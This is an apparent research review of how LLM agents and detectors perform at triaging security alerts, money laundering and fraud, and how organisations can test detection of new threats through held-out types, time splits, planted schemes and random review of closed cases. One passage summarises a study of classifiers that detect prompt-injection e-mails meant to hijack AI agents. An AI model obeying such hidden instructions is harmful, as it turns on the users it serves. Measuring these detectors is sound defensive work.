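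The three models were also poor at naming typologies. The best macro-F1 with any prompt was 30.3 percent. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the nine classes so that each counts equally. Random guessing would score about 11 percent. If a bank routed cases to teams or specialist agents based on the typology a model named, most cases would go to the wrong one.

Models can also mistake harmless activity in computer logs for an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) split logs into chunks of 400 lines and asked five models whether each chunk showed an attack. In one of the two datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Unusual file names and bursts of activity caused many of the false alarms.

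Both models caught all five attacks in that dataset, but GPT-5's result is more impressive because of how catches were counted. An attack counted as caught if the model flagged any chunk from it, and each attack filled at least three chunks, so a model that flagged 80 percent of chunks at random would catch each attack at least 99 percent of the time.

### Agents that search for their own evidence

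Agents that have to find the evidence themselves tend to make the opposite mistake and close too many cases. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, around their sample of 1,247 security alerts. It gives an agent one alert and four days of recorded computer and network activity to search. The agent decides what to search for and when to stop, then closes or escalates the alert. The researchers compared five common ways of organising this work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

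All five approaches missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. The simplest, which allowed up to three searches and then a decision, did best, missing 40.4 percent. Running three separate investigations and taking a majority vote missed 54.2 percent. The worst approach missed 70.2 percent, although it made the agent check its own decision by writing and answering questions.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One approach, in which each result guides the next search, closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3 percent when at least one did. But an agent that searches for the wrong computer, or an hour too late, also gets an empty result. A bank's agent could make the same mistake with the refund scheme if it searched the student's account for payments from strangers, found none and closed the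 case.

A later system found at least some records for every attack alert in the sample, so an agent that searched well could have found information on the attacks for which searches had returned nothing. Those attacks may have been harder to investigate, since some attacks leave few traces.

Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones, and most of these reversals happened without any new evidence. In the approach with checking questions, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions and overturned 132 right ones.

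The five approaches also missed different attacks. Together they escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88 percent, while the best single approach escalated 60 percent. All five used the same underlying model, so many of the misses came from how the agent investigated, and avoiding them may not have required a more capable model.

### Demanding more evidence before closing

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. The first investigates and commits to a proposed decision. A second agent, which cannot see the first agent's private reasoning, challenges the proposal. A third then decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA escalates a case only if it has concrete evidence of an attack. It closes a case only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. It treats an empty result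 as a gap in the evidence.

With the same model and the same alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1 percent. Attacks made up 18.0 percent of all alerts, and AIDA escalated 18.4 percent. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

AIDA's low miss rate seems to come from the way the first agent investigates, including its instructions about empty results, and probably not from the independent challenge. Tsegai and colleagues did not test those instructions separately, but on a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system. Removing only the challenger raised the number to 52, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra agents helped mainly by reducing unnecessary escalations. In the main test, the third agent overturned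 31 proposed decisions, all of them false alarms.

The alerts were also easier to sort than AIDA's results suggest. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that respond to failed requests to a web server, and neither rule produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have caught all but 5 of the attack alerts, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest. AIDA did not have this information, so its result is still a real achievement, but it gives little evidence of how well AIDA detects attacks that look like normal activity. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not involve web scanning.

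AIDA also did well on a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft as well as scanning. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms among 337 alerts. In both scenarios, though, AIDA could catch only attacks that a detector had already flagged.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Two other security benchmarks from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) found that the best of five models correctly flagged only 3.8 percent of malicious events. The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI agents for security teams. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) found that agents reached 91 to 96 percent of the conclusions expected of a competent investigator. These researchers work for Legion Security, which is also a security vendor.

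| | Cyber Defense Benchmark | LEGION |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Raw Windows logs and no hints | An alert that names, for example, the affected person's e-mail address |
| Records to search | 75,000 to 135,000 | At least 600,000 |
| Required answer | The exact time of every malicious event | A written report |
| Main score | Share of malicious events flagged | Share of expected findings in the report |
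| Model behind the main result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| Result | 3.8% | 91–96% |

The choice of model can't explain most of the gap between the two tests, although GPT-5.5 may well be better at investigating cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was used in both. Its detection rate levelled off at around 2 percent in Simbian's test, according to Security Today (2026). In LEGION, it produced 82 and 84 percent of the expected findings with two agent designs, but only 37 percent with a third.

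A limit on the number of searches is not a good explanation either. LEGION allowed only 20 calls to the model per investigation, but Security Today reports that in Simbian's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they treated the task as complete, so a higher limit would not have helped.

The scoring method matters much more. An attack can leave hundreds of log entries, so an agent that understands the attack but lists only a few of them scores badly if every entry counts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent on its best ATT&CK tactic, according to Security Today. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a coverage score of 0.46 for the same model in a test where it found 4.49 percent of the flags. LEGION's main score is more lenient because it requires only the right conclusions, but between 28 and 39 percent of the suspicious addresses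 and domains listed in the reports scored this way had nothing to do with the attack.

The starting point probably matters a great deal too, although nobody has varied it separately from the scoring. LEGION's agents start out knowing that something looked suspicious, whom it affected and roughly when, as a triage agent with a good alert would. In Simbian's test, the agent has to find the first clue itself, as it would if a new threat had triggered no alert. The 3.8 percent figure exaggerates the models' weakness, but it comes from conditions closer to those an agent would face with a threat that is on no list.

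An older result from Simbian also suggests that how a task is structured can matter more than which model performs it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* reports that models available in 2025 completed 61 to 67 percent of investigation tasks when Simbian's software had divided the work into defined steps. Simbian sells that software, so it has an interest in showing that models need it.

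### Unfinished investigations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, chose a starting point between these two. They rebuilt 56 intrusions from published reports and gave agents three leads, only one of which belonged to the attack. The main experiments tested eleven models on ten of the intrusions. On average, the models gathered enough evidence to prove 44.3 percent of the attackers' provable actions, but cited enough in their final reports to prove only 25.0 percent, so a security team that read only the report would miss some of what the agent had found.

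The choice of model made a large difference here. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra gathered sufficient evidence for 80.3 percent of the actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0 percent. The searches supplied with the leads produced 16.4 percent by themselves, so both agents had extended the investigation well beyond what they were given. (The 44.3 percent average is lower partly because it includes tests in which the researchers had removed some of the logs.)

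The 24 cases in *AMLBench*, cryptocurrency thefts and frauds from 2018 to 2025, are the most realistic financial cases among these benchmarks. Each investigation starts with a few transfers already known to be illicit, and the agent has to find the rest. GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.8 percent precision and 59.7 percent recall. It submitted few wrong transfers in most cases, but in one case where it found every relevant transfer, its precision was only 15 percent.

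In the three largest cases, recall was below 2 percent. One of these, the theft from the exchange Bybit, involved 199,518 laundering transfers. The agent saw about 2 percent of them within its limit of 50 rounds of queries and submitted 2,085 transfers, of which 94 percent were correct. Even if all 2,085 had been correct, recall would have been about 1 percent. The agent's judgement was good, but it left most of the money trail unexplored, which a bank could not tell from the precision alone.

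### Fixed procedures or free investigation

A fixed procedure might help agents that stop too early and overlook evidence. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* with CyberTeam, a set of 30 tasks such as identifying the group behind an attack or recommending a fix. Their workflow leads the model through the tasks in a sensible order, with a set of standard operations for each. They compared this with open-ended alternatives that gave the model instructions, examples or encouragement to reason step by step.

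The workflow did better with all eleven models on all five tasks about responding to an attack. With GPT-5.1, for example, the workflow included the right security advisory in its top ten suggestions 94 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the best open-ended prompt.

Part of this advantage came from the workflow's ability to retrieve current advisories, whereas an open-ended prompt about the ransomware LockBit produced only general advice about isolating computers and checking backups. Retrieval can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.1 also improved by more than 20 percent at putting the events of an attack in order, a task for which the workflow used no retrieval.

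In LEGION, Amouyal and colleagues compared agents that were free to choose their own searches with playbooks in which experts had fixed the sequence of searches in advance and a model then wrote the report. The agents found significantly more. This is compatible with CyberTeam's result, because CyberTeam's workflow still lets the model choose which tasks to carry out and how to reason about them, while LEGION's playbooks run the same searches regardless of what earlier ones return. CyberTeam also relies on databases of known threats, where a good procedure can lead directly to the answer.

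For new threats, the ability to change course is probably worth more. Meng and colleagues themselves warn that strict procedures can limit flexibility with zero-day threats, which exploit flaws that defenders don't know about. A reasonable compromise would be to let an agent choose its own searches but require certain checks before it may close a case, roughly as AIDA does.

### Known attacks and the missing comparison with people

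All these benchmarks use known techniques, so they test how well agents investigate but not whether the agents recognise something new. Chona and colleagues used recordings of 106 attack procedures from the ATT&CK catalogue, and Wang and colleagues worked from published reports. The laundering in *AMLworld-Compact* includes eight standard patterns, and the thefts in *AMLBench* are public knowledge.

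The cases that agents found hardest in LEGION may give some idea of how agents would handle new threats. Agents reached 38 to 75 percent of the expected findings when a fraudster diverted invoice payments through ordinary-looking e-mails over several weeks, and 52 to 72 percent when an employee downloaded large amounts of data before resigning. Both crimes are well known, but neither contains a single event that is clearly malicious, so the agent has to notice that a series of permitted actions is unusual for that person. With the refund scheme, the agent would also have no typology to guide its search.

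None of these benchmarks compares LLM agents with human investigators on new schemes. An unpublished comparison may exist, perhaps inside a bank. Amouyal and colleagues write that agents fail in different ways from humans, but add that the larger comparison with humans needed to show this is still under way. That comparison would also use their existing scenarios, all based on known kinds of attack.

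The agents' miss rates are hard to judge without human results on the same cases. Few people could find the exact time of every malicious event among 100,000 log records, and nobody would expect one investigator to trace all 199,518 Bybit transfers by hand. But an experienced analyst would probably know that a search that returns nothing may have been badly chosen, and could call the employee whose account looked odd, as FireEye's staff did.

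## How to measure whether a system can detect new threats

Most published benchmarks use known attacks and schemes, so an organisation has to run its own test to find out whether its system would notice a new threat. The usual way of scoring a detector overstates its ability to detect new threats.

### Why a high score can mislead

Developers usually pool all their labelled cases, train the system on a random part and test it on the rest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this overstates the performance of classifiers for malicious prompts, such as an e-mail with hidden instructions meant to hijack the AI agent that reads it. The study used 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets. With random splits, the AUC was 0.996, which means a harmless prompt had a 0.4 percent chance of ranking above a malicious one. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell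 to 0.912 and that chance rose to 8.8 percent.

With a random split, the training and test examples come from the same datasets, and most of those datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier can therefore label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. Fomin trained another classifier to predict the source dataset, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that clues to the source cause the whole gap, and removing 14 clues that Fomin had identified hardly changed the score.

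Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, found a similar shortcut in Elliptic2, a public dataset of 121,810 small networks of Bitcoin transfers. The label "suspicious" depends on who sent the money. With a random split, a model using 456 measurements reached an average precision of 0.975, and a lookup of how often each sender had sent money into suspicious networks in the training data reached 0.954. When Uddin tested on senders absent from the training data, the full model fell to 0.746, and a model that used only how the money moved and who received it fell from 0.619 to 0.186.

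The shortcut was negligible in a related dataset, Elliptic++, where each sender is a single Bitcoin address that may appear only once or twice, so each organisation has to check its own data. At a bank, a random split could put half of a mule gang's accounts in the training data and half in the test data.

Better test designs keep the training and test cases further apart, but they differ in what the threat is new to.

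| Test | The threat is new to | What the test can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a type | The detector and the list | What a language model already knows about the type |
| Split by time | The detector, sometimes the list | Threats nobody has recognised yet |
| Use cases from after the model's release | The model | Threats nobody has recognised yet |
| Plant invented schemes | The list, probably the model, possibly the world | Schemes the inventors can't think of |
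| Compare narrow and open instructions | Only the assigned task | Threats the model can't recognise |
| Review closed cases at random | Any of these | Threats the reviewers can't recognise |

### Holding out a type

To hold out a type of threat from an LLM agent, a team has to remove it from the typology library, the examples in the prompt, the earlier cases the agent can retrieve and the training data of any detector that selects its cases. The team sets the alert threshold without using the held-out type, then runs the same test cases through a second version of the system that had access to that type. The difference in recall is the drop in detection caused by not knowing the type. The team can then test benign twins, which are harmless cases that closely resemble the threat cases, to check whether the system recognised the harm or something incidental.

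The team should also check that the separation worked. With Uddin's random split, 91 percent of the suspicious test networks shared a sender with a suspicious network in the training data. Holding out senders reduced this to 6.5 percent.

Testers have to judge how much to remove. Fomin's classifier correctly classified 71 percent of openly harmful requests when its training data lacked one of the two datasets of such requests, and 45 percent when it lacked both. For two other kinds of attack, removing the whole category made almost no more difference than removing one dataset. If a bank hides one description of mule accounts but leaves a similar one in the library, it is testing whether the system can detect a variant of a known threat rather than a new one.

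### Splitting by time

A time split trains the system on older cases and tests it on newer ones, as in real use. *DRMD* (2025), on malware detection, gives three rules for doing this fairly. All training cases must be older than the test cases. All test cases must come from the same period, because if the harmless files were older than the malicious ones, a detector could tell them apart by age. The share of malware in the test must also be realistic. In addition, the team must choose its alert threshold before looking at the test period, as *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out for computer intrusions.

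Scores often fall a long way on data from a later period. The fraud detector in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) had an average precision of 0.925 on its validation data and 0.537 on a later period. Fraud was rarer in the later period, which lowers average precision even if the detector is as good as before. But AUC, which doesn't depend on how common fraud is, also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853, so the detector's ranking got worse.

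Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, shows that a changed base rate can dominate the result. Late in the test period of the original Elliptic dataset, the share of fraud drops from 11.6 to 0.3 percent, and the detectors nearly stop working. The transactions look much the same as before, so Maganti attributes the collapse mainly to the base rate. As Uddin notes, the researchers who released the dataset had already reported that all their methods did poorly after a dark market shut down late in the data. But the main scores in that study and several later ones covered the whole period, which concealed the collapse. A team that splits by time should report results for each month or quarter, along with the number of threats in it. One of Maganti's time steps contained only three fraudulent transactions out of 960, too few to give a reliable score.

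The date of the split also affects the score. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) recommends averaging over several dates, because a method can do well on one by luck. Two Android malware detectors averaged 0.72 and 0.70 over different splits, but each detector's score varied between splits by much more than the 0.02 gap between those averages.

Some systems continue to perform well on later data. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a malware detector that uses a language model and retrieves similar code from older samples. Over about 18 months, its F1 score fell only from 0.968 to 0.951, while that of a detector based on fixed file features fell from 0.948 to 0.905. *AsmRAG* attributes its detector's stability to the malicious logic that new variants share with old samples, so the result is evidence about variants more than about unprecedented attacks. A time split also has the selective-labels problem,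 because cases of a scheme that a bank never recognised count as harmless in the test.

### Cases from after the model's release

An LLM agent may have read during training about a threat that is missing from its owner's typologies. To rule this out, a team can test it on cases that became public only after the model was released. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is a less reliable dividing line than its release date. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about a physics competition, points out that the cutoff usually describes the first and largest stage of training, and that developers may add newer material in later stages.

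In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered nearly all of 20 questions about security incidents from challenges published after its knowledge cutoff of September 2024. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so some of the challenges may have been public for months before the model was finished.

Developers sometimes check for memorisation by looking for a drop in scores on material from after the model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that this drop can disappear when a language model rewrites the questions, even though the underlying material stays the same. The absence of a drop is therefore only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answers.

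The team also has to stop the agent from looking up the case on the web. Even then, a recent case may belong to an old type, as all nine of the newest exploits in the web-attack experiment did. An organisation that adopts a model released last month will have almost no cases to test it on.

### Planting invented schemes

Evaluators can also invent a threat and add it to real or realistic records. *ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) did this with companies' purchase and payment records. Its "typology-shift" test includes fraud patterns that were absent from the training data. Recall fell for every model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the best model had scored 0.65 to 0.67 on the ordinary purchasing tests, and it lost about 0.09 on this one. The synthetic patterns come from written rules and include familiar frauds, such as duplicate invoices and purchases split to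 stay below an approval limit, so a pattern that is new to the detector can already be known to auditors.

Epidemiologists have planted simulated outbreaks in real health data for much longer. As *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* explains, the researchers then know exactly how many cases they added and when. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, made 300 copies of two years of New York emergency-room data and added one citywide outbreak to each. They compared six methods, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent of days. By their overall count, the best method found 19 percent of the outbreaks and the one the city was using found 11 percent. (Their breakdown by size and shape gives the best method at least 27 percent in every group, so the overall figure must come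 from a different calculation.)

An outbreak counted as detected if the method raised an alarm on any day of it, so longer outbreaks were easier to detect by chance. A system that raises alarms on a random 5 percent of days has a 54 percent chance of raising at least one during a 15-day outbreak. The best method detected 45 to 65 percent of the outbreaks that spread from person to person, which lasted 15 to 32 days, so it may have done no better than chance. Its result for large one-day outbreaks is much more convincing, because it detected 95 percent of them and random alarms at the same rate would have detected 5 percent. The city's own method detected 35 percent. To estimate how many detections are due to chance, a team can run the method on the same records without the planted cases and count how many of the alarms still occur.

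The real records may also contain outbreaks that nobody knows about. Mathes and colleagues had to count alarms about those as false, which made every method look less precise than it was.

A bank could plant the refund scheme in the same way. Someone who knows payments well but did not build the system would work out the steps from what a criminal needs to achieve. The team would then write the transactions into copies of real account histories and enter them at the start of the process. Putting them straight into the agent's queue would skip the monitoring rules, which may be the part most likely to miss them. A language model could help generate schemes, but it should not be the model under test, which might easily detect schemes it had generated. The number of schemes matters more than the number of accounts in each, since repeating one scheme does not test whether the system can detect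 others.

### Changing only the instruction

A team can measure how much the task itself limits an agent by repeating Shin's comparison on its own cases. The team runs each case twice, once with the agent's normal instruction and once with an open one. As in the radiology test, it counts a threat only if the agent reports it under the open instruction.

When a bank compares two runs of an agent with different instructions, both runs need the same false-alarm rate. Fomin asked a small Llama model to judge whether prompts were malicious and tried several wordings of the instruction. With one wording, the model caught 11 percent of the attacks hidden in e-mails and other outside material, and flagged 1.4 percent of harmless prompts. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93 percent but flagged 18.9 percent of harmless prompts. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the second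 wording made the model better at recognising attacks or just more likely to flag any prompt. If the agent gives each case a score instead of a yes or no, the team can set a separate threshold for each instruction so that both runs escalate the same share of harmless cases.

### Reviewing closed cases at random

All these tests use threats that somebody has recognised or invented. To sample the real threats a system missed, an organisation has to pick closed cases at random and investigate them again, with more time and evidence than the original review allowed. The sample should include activity that never raised an alert, because the monitoring rules can miss a new threat, and then no agent reviews it. Organisations can also reopen cases to discover new schemes, but they would choose the most promising cases for that, and those can't be used directly to estimate how many threats the system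 misses.

Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 closed cases and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all closed cases were harmful, and the reviewers recognised every threat, the chance of finding none in n cases would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 cases, the upper bound on p is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the bank closed a million cases that year, it could still have missed 1,000 threats. If it caught 800 in the same year, its recall could be anywhere from 44 to 100 percent.

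Lowering the limit to 100 missed threats would require 30,000 reviews that find none. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about eight people a year.

### Making a small sample go further

A team can get more out of its reviews by sampling most heavily where it expects misses. It divides the closed cases into groups, samples each group at a different rate, and gives every sampled case a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. A miss in a group sampled at 2 percent counts as 50. The weighted total is right on average, because each miss in that group has a 1 in 50 chance of adding 50 to the count. These are called Horvitz-Thompson weights, after the statisticians who published the method in 1952.

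Nitarach and colleagues used this method in *AMLworld-Compact* to avoid running language models on more than a million transactions. They kept all 1,251 laundering transactions and the 363 harmless ones that supervised models rated most suspicious, each with a weight of 1. They divided the remaining harmless transactions into three groups of about 335,000 to 345,000, based on how hard they were for the supervised models to classify, and drew 713 from each group. Each of these sampled transactions has a weight of about 470 to 484. A system that flags every transaction has a precision of 33.3 percent without the weights and 0.123 percent with them, the same as on the full data.

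Nitarach and colleagues already knew which transactions were laundering, so they used weights to correct the number of false alarms. A bank reviewing closed cases would instead use weights to estimate how many laundering cases it had missed. The table shows how 3,000 reviews might turn out at a bank that closed a million cases.

| Closed cases | Number | Reviewed | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
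|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typology fits well | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Unusual for the customer | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| All others | 940,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | | 8 | 160 |

If the bank had missed 160 threats, a simple random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained none of them. But the reviewers found eight, which is enough to learn something about what the system misses.

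The estimate is least certain for the last group. By the rule of three, that group could still contain as many as 2,820 missed threats, and a single miss found there would have added 940 to the estimate. Nitarach and colleagues note that the usual formula for sampling error gives zero for any group whose sampled cases all have the same result, even though the unsampled cases may differ. They used a more cautious calculation, which produced wide ranges.

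A new scheme that looks ordinary, like the refund scheme, would be in that last group. Stratified sampling therefore works best for threats that look at least slightly odd. If the bank moved 1,400 reviews from the first two groups to the last, the limit for that group would fall to about 1,175, but the bank would know less about the other two.

### Who judges the cases

Somebody has to decide what counts as a missed threat, and that decision can be wrong. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan a test of a malware system and state that the labels in their datasets are not ground truth.

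For closed cases, the best judges are experienced investigators who did not make the original decision. They should reach a verdict before seeing the agent's explanation and be able to look beyond the original file, for example by asking the customer. Two people should judge each case separately, although their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. Shin's two language-model judges agreed almost perfectly, but two judges who have never heard of a scheme will also agree that it is harmless. A language model could review far more cases than people, but if it is the same model the agent uses, it will probably miss many of the same threats.

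Let s be the share of real threats that reviewers recognise and f the share of harmless cases that they wrongly judge harmful. If they judge a share q of a random sample harmful, the best estimate of the true share is

(q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose reviewers judge 6 of 3,000 cases (0.2 percent) to be missed threats. If they recognise 60 percent of threats and wrongly flag one harmless case in 2,000, the true share is about 0.25 percent, or 2,500 missed threats per million cases. If they wrongly flag one in 500, all six could be mistakes. Fully investigating each apparent miss removes most of these errors and takes little work, because there are so few of them.

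Threats that the reviewers miss are harder to correct for. If they find no threats in n cases and catch a share s of the threats they see, the upper bound on the miss rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). With s at 60 percent, 3,000 clean reviews allow for about 1,670 misses in a million, compared with 1,000 if reviewers caught every threat. To estimate s, the team can mix planted threats into the cases without telling the reviewers which ones they are. This should also keep reviewers alert, since people often overlook targets that rarely appear. The estimate will be too high if real new schemes are harder to recognise than invented ones.

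The team needs to repeat this whenever the reviewers or their methods change. *Individual and population level uncertainty interact*, a simulation of disease surveillance, shows that a new test for individual patients can make outbreak detection worse if nobody adjusts how often the programme tests or when it raises an alarm. Similarly, a bank that hires better reviewers may find more misses even if its system has not changed.

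With planted schemes, the inventor knows which cases are harmful, but someone still has to judge whether the system escalated them for the right reason. An agent might escalate the student's account because of an outdated address and never mention the refunds. Counting such escalations as successes would overstate recall on new threats. The judge should be independent of the inventor and the agent's developers, and should read the agent's reasons without knowing which system wrote them. Before the test, an outside investigator should confirm that the invented scheme could work.

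### What to report

An organisation could report three results together: recall on known and hidden types, the estimated number of misses among closed cases, and how long it takes to recognise a new scheme.

Evaluators should measure recall on known and hidden types at the same false-alarm rate. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) planted 310 outbreaks in Seattle's health data and compared six methods at the same alert rate, 1 percent. Evaluators should report recall separately for each hidden type, because an average would not show failures such as the low detection rate for Ebola in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*. They should also state how many types they tested. If a system catches all of ten planted schemes, the 95 percent lower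 confidence bound on its detection rate for schemes of that kind is only 74 percent.

An estimate of how many threats were missed among closed cases should be reported with its upper limit, the number of reviews, and an estimate of the reviewers' own recall. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "no misses found" is based on 30 reviews or 30,000.

The time to recognition runs from a scheme's first case to the day somebody describes it well enough for others to look for it. Investigators usually have to search old records to date the first case once the scheme is known, so an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days may never find it. Planted schemes avoid this problem because their start is known. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* measures the time from a simulated release of spores to the first report, and compares it with the time doctors would have taken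 to find a case through a blood test. A bank could compare the date its system first reports a scheme with the date of the first customer complaint or police inquiry.

Speed also has to be measured at a fixed false-alarm rate, because a system that raises alarms constantly will always be early. Alharbi and Syed plan to fix this rate when they measure how many weeks pass between a serious drop in a malware detector's performance and the alarm about it. An average time to recognition leaves out the schemes that nobody has recognised yet, which may be the slowest. A count of the planted schemes still unrecognised after, say, six months is more informative.

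## How to keep new threats detectable, and what it costs

Most safeguards for detecting new threats take reviewers' time away from cases that look more promising. Researchers have tested a few safeguards on real records, mainly from customs and tax offices, while the case for others rests on reasoning and single examples.

### Inspecting cases that look harmless

A system that investigates only its highest-scoring cases learns nothing about fraud that gets low scores. The simplest remedy is to reserve some inspections for cases it would have let through.

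Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, using import records from three African countries. Officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the records identify even the fraudulent imports that a more selective office would have missed. The researchers simulated an office that inspects 10 percent of imports and retrains its model every week on the results. One version always inspected the imports with the highest fraud scores, while the other chose a tenth of its inspections at random. The table shows the extra duty each version collected, as a share of what a perfect choice of inspections would have collected.

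| Country | Highest scores only | A tenth at random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the random inspections covered only 1 percent of imports, so they could have collected only about 1 percent of the available duty. Nearly all the gain came from what the model learned from them. Trade was changing quickly, and for one group of goods the main country of origin changed within two years. Random choice did almost as well as more sophisticated ways of choosing the exploratory inspections, which raised the result to 57.7 percent at most.

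*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a different model and added a fourth country. Random inspections helped in two countries, where the best shares were 10 and 20 percent of inspections, but in the other two it was best to have none. In country T, the model without random inspections ended up doing worse than random selection. Over the last two years it collected 9.0 percent of the available duty, while an office that chose every inspection at random would have collected 9.7 percent.

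Customs offices can't know in advance how much exploration they need, so Mai and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the amount according to how much new imports differ from recent ones and how well past inspections have worked. Among imports declared by new importers in country T, the method collected 13.2 percent of the available duty, compared with 1.1 percent for the model that never explored. This is only a rough test for new schemes, because a new importer may commit an old kind of fraud. In country M, where exploration was unnecessary, the method collected 56.2 percent instead of 61.9 percent.

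Random inspections would find much less fraud at a bank than at customs. Country T had about 16,000 imports a week, and the simulated office chose about 160 of them at random. With 8 percent of imports fraudulent, it would have found about 13 frauds a week. If a new scheme makes up 1 in 10,000 of a bank's unflagged cases, 160 random reviews a week would find one case about every 62 weeks. Customs officers can also open the box and see what is inside, whereas a bank's reviewer may not recognize the new scheme and may close the case again.

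### Choosing where to look

A more realistic number for one bank might be 50 reviews a week, which at half an hour each would take about two-thirds of one person's time. If the bank chose cases at random, it would find one case of the new scheme about every 200 weeks. If it could choose cases 50 times as likely to contain the scheme, the wait would fall to about four weeks. If reviewers recognised the scheme in only 60 percent of the cases that contained it, the waits would be 333 weeks and nearly seven weeks.

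It is hard to improve the odds without knowing what the scheme looks like. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes setting aside part of the investigation budget for exploratory checks. One option is to check transactions that the model rates close to 50 percent likely to be fraud. This should help the model with borderline cases, but it would miss any new threat that the model confidently classifies as harmless, as ModernBERT did with many of the hidden traversal attacks.

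In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) propose that insurers choose claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim rated 40 percent likely to be fraudulent would be 100 times as likely to be investigated as one rated 0.4 percent. In their simulations, an insurer that always chose the claims rated most likely to be fraudulent could keep learning the wrong warning signs no matter how many it investigated, while random selection appeared to converge on the right ones. They have not proved that this holds in general.

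When fraud is rare, drawing claims at random in proportion to their ratings can greatly reduce the number of frauds found. Suppose an insurer rates 100 claims as 40 percent likely to be fraudulent and 9,900 as 0.4 percent likely. The ratings in each group add up to almost the same total, so about half of the investigations would go to the low-rated claims. If the ratings are right, 40 investigations would find about 8 frauds, compared with about 16 if all 40 went to the high-rated claims.

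For a bank, a mixture seems better than any single rule. The weighted sample it can use to estimate its misses would also work here, because it contains mostly odd-looking cases but includes some ordinary ones.

### What the tax authority gained and gave up

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long aimed most of its audits at tax returns that look wrong, while a smaller research programme audits a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to find new kinds of evasion. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an agency that could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

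Their own method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and draws more heavily from the riskier groups. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. The bias in the table is how far the estimate of average underpayment was from the truth, averaged over 20 simulations. The spread is the standard deviation of the error across the simulations.

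| Choice of audits | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, about a tenth random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted groups | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

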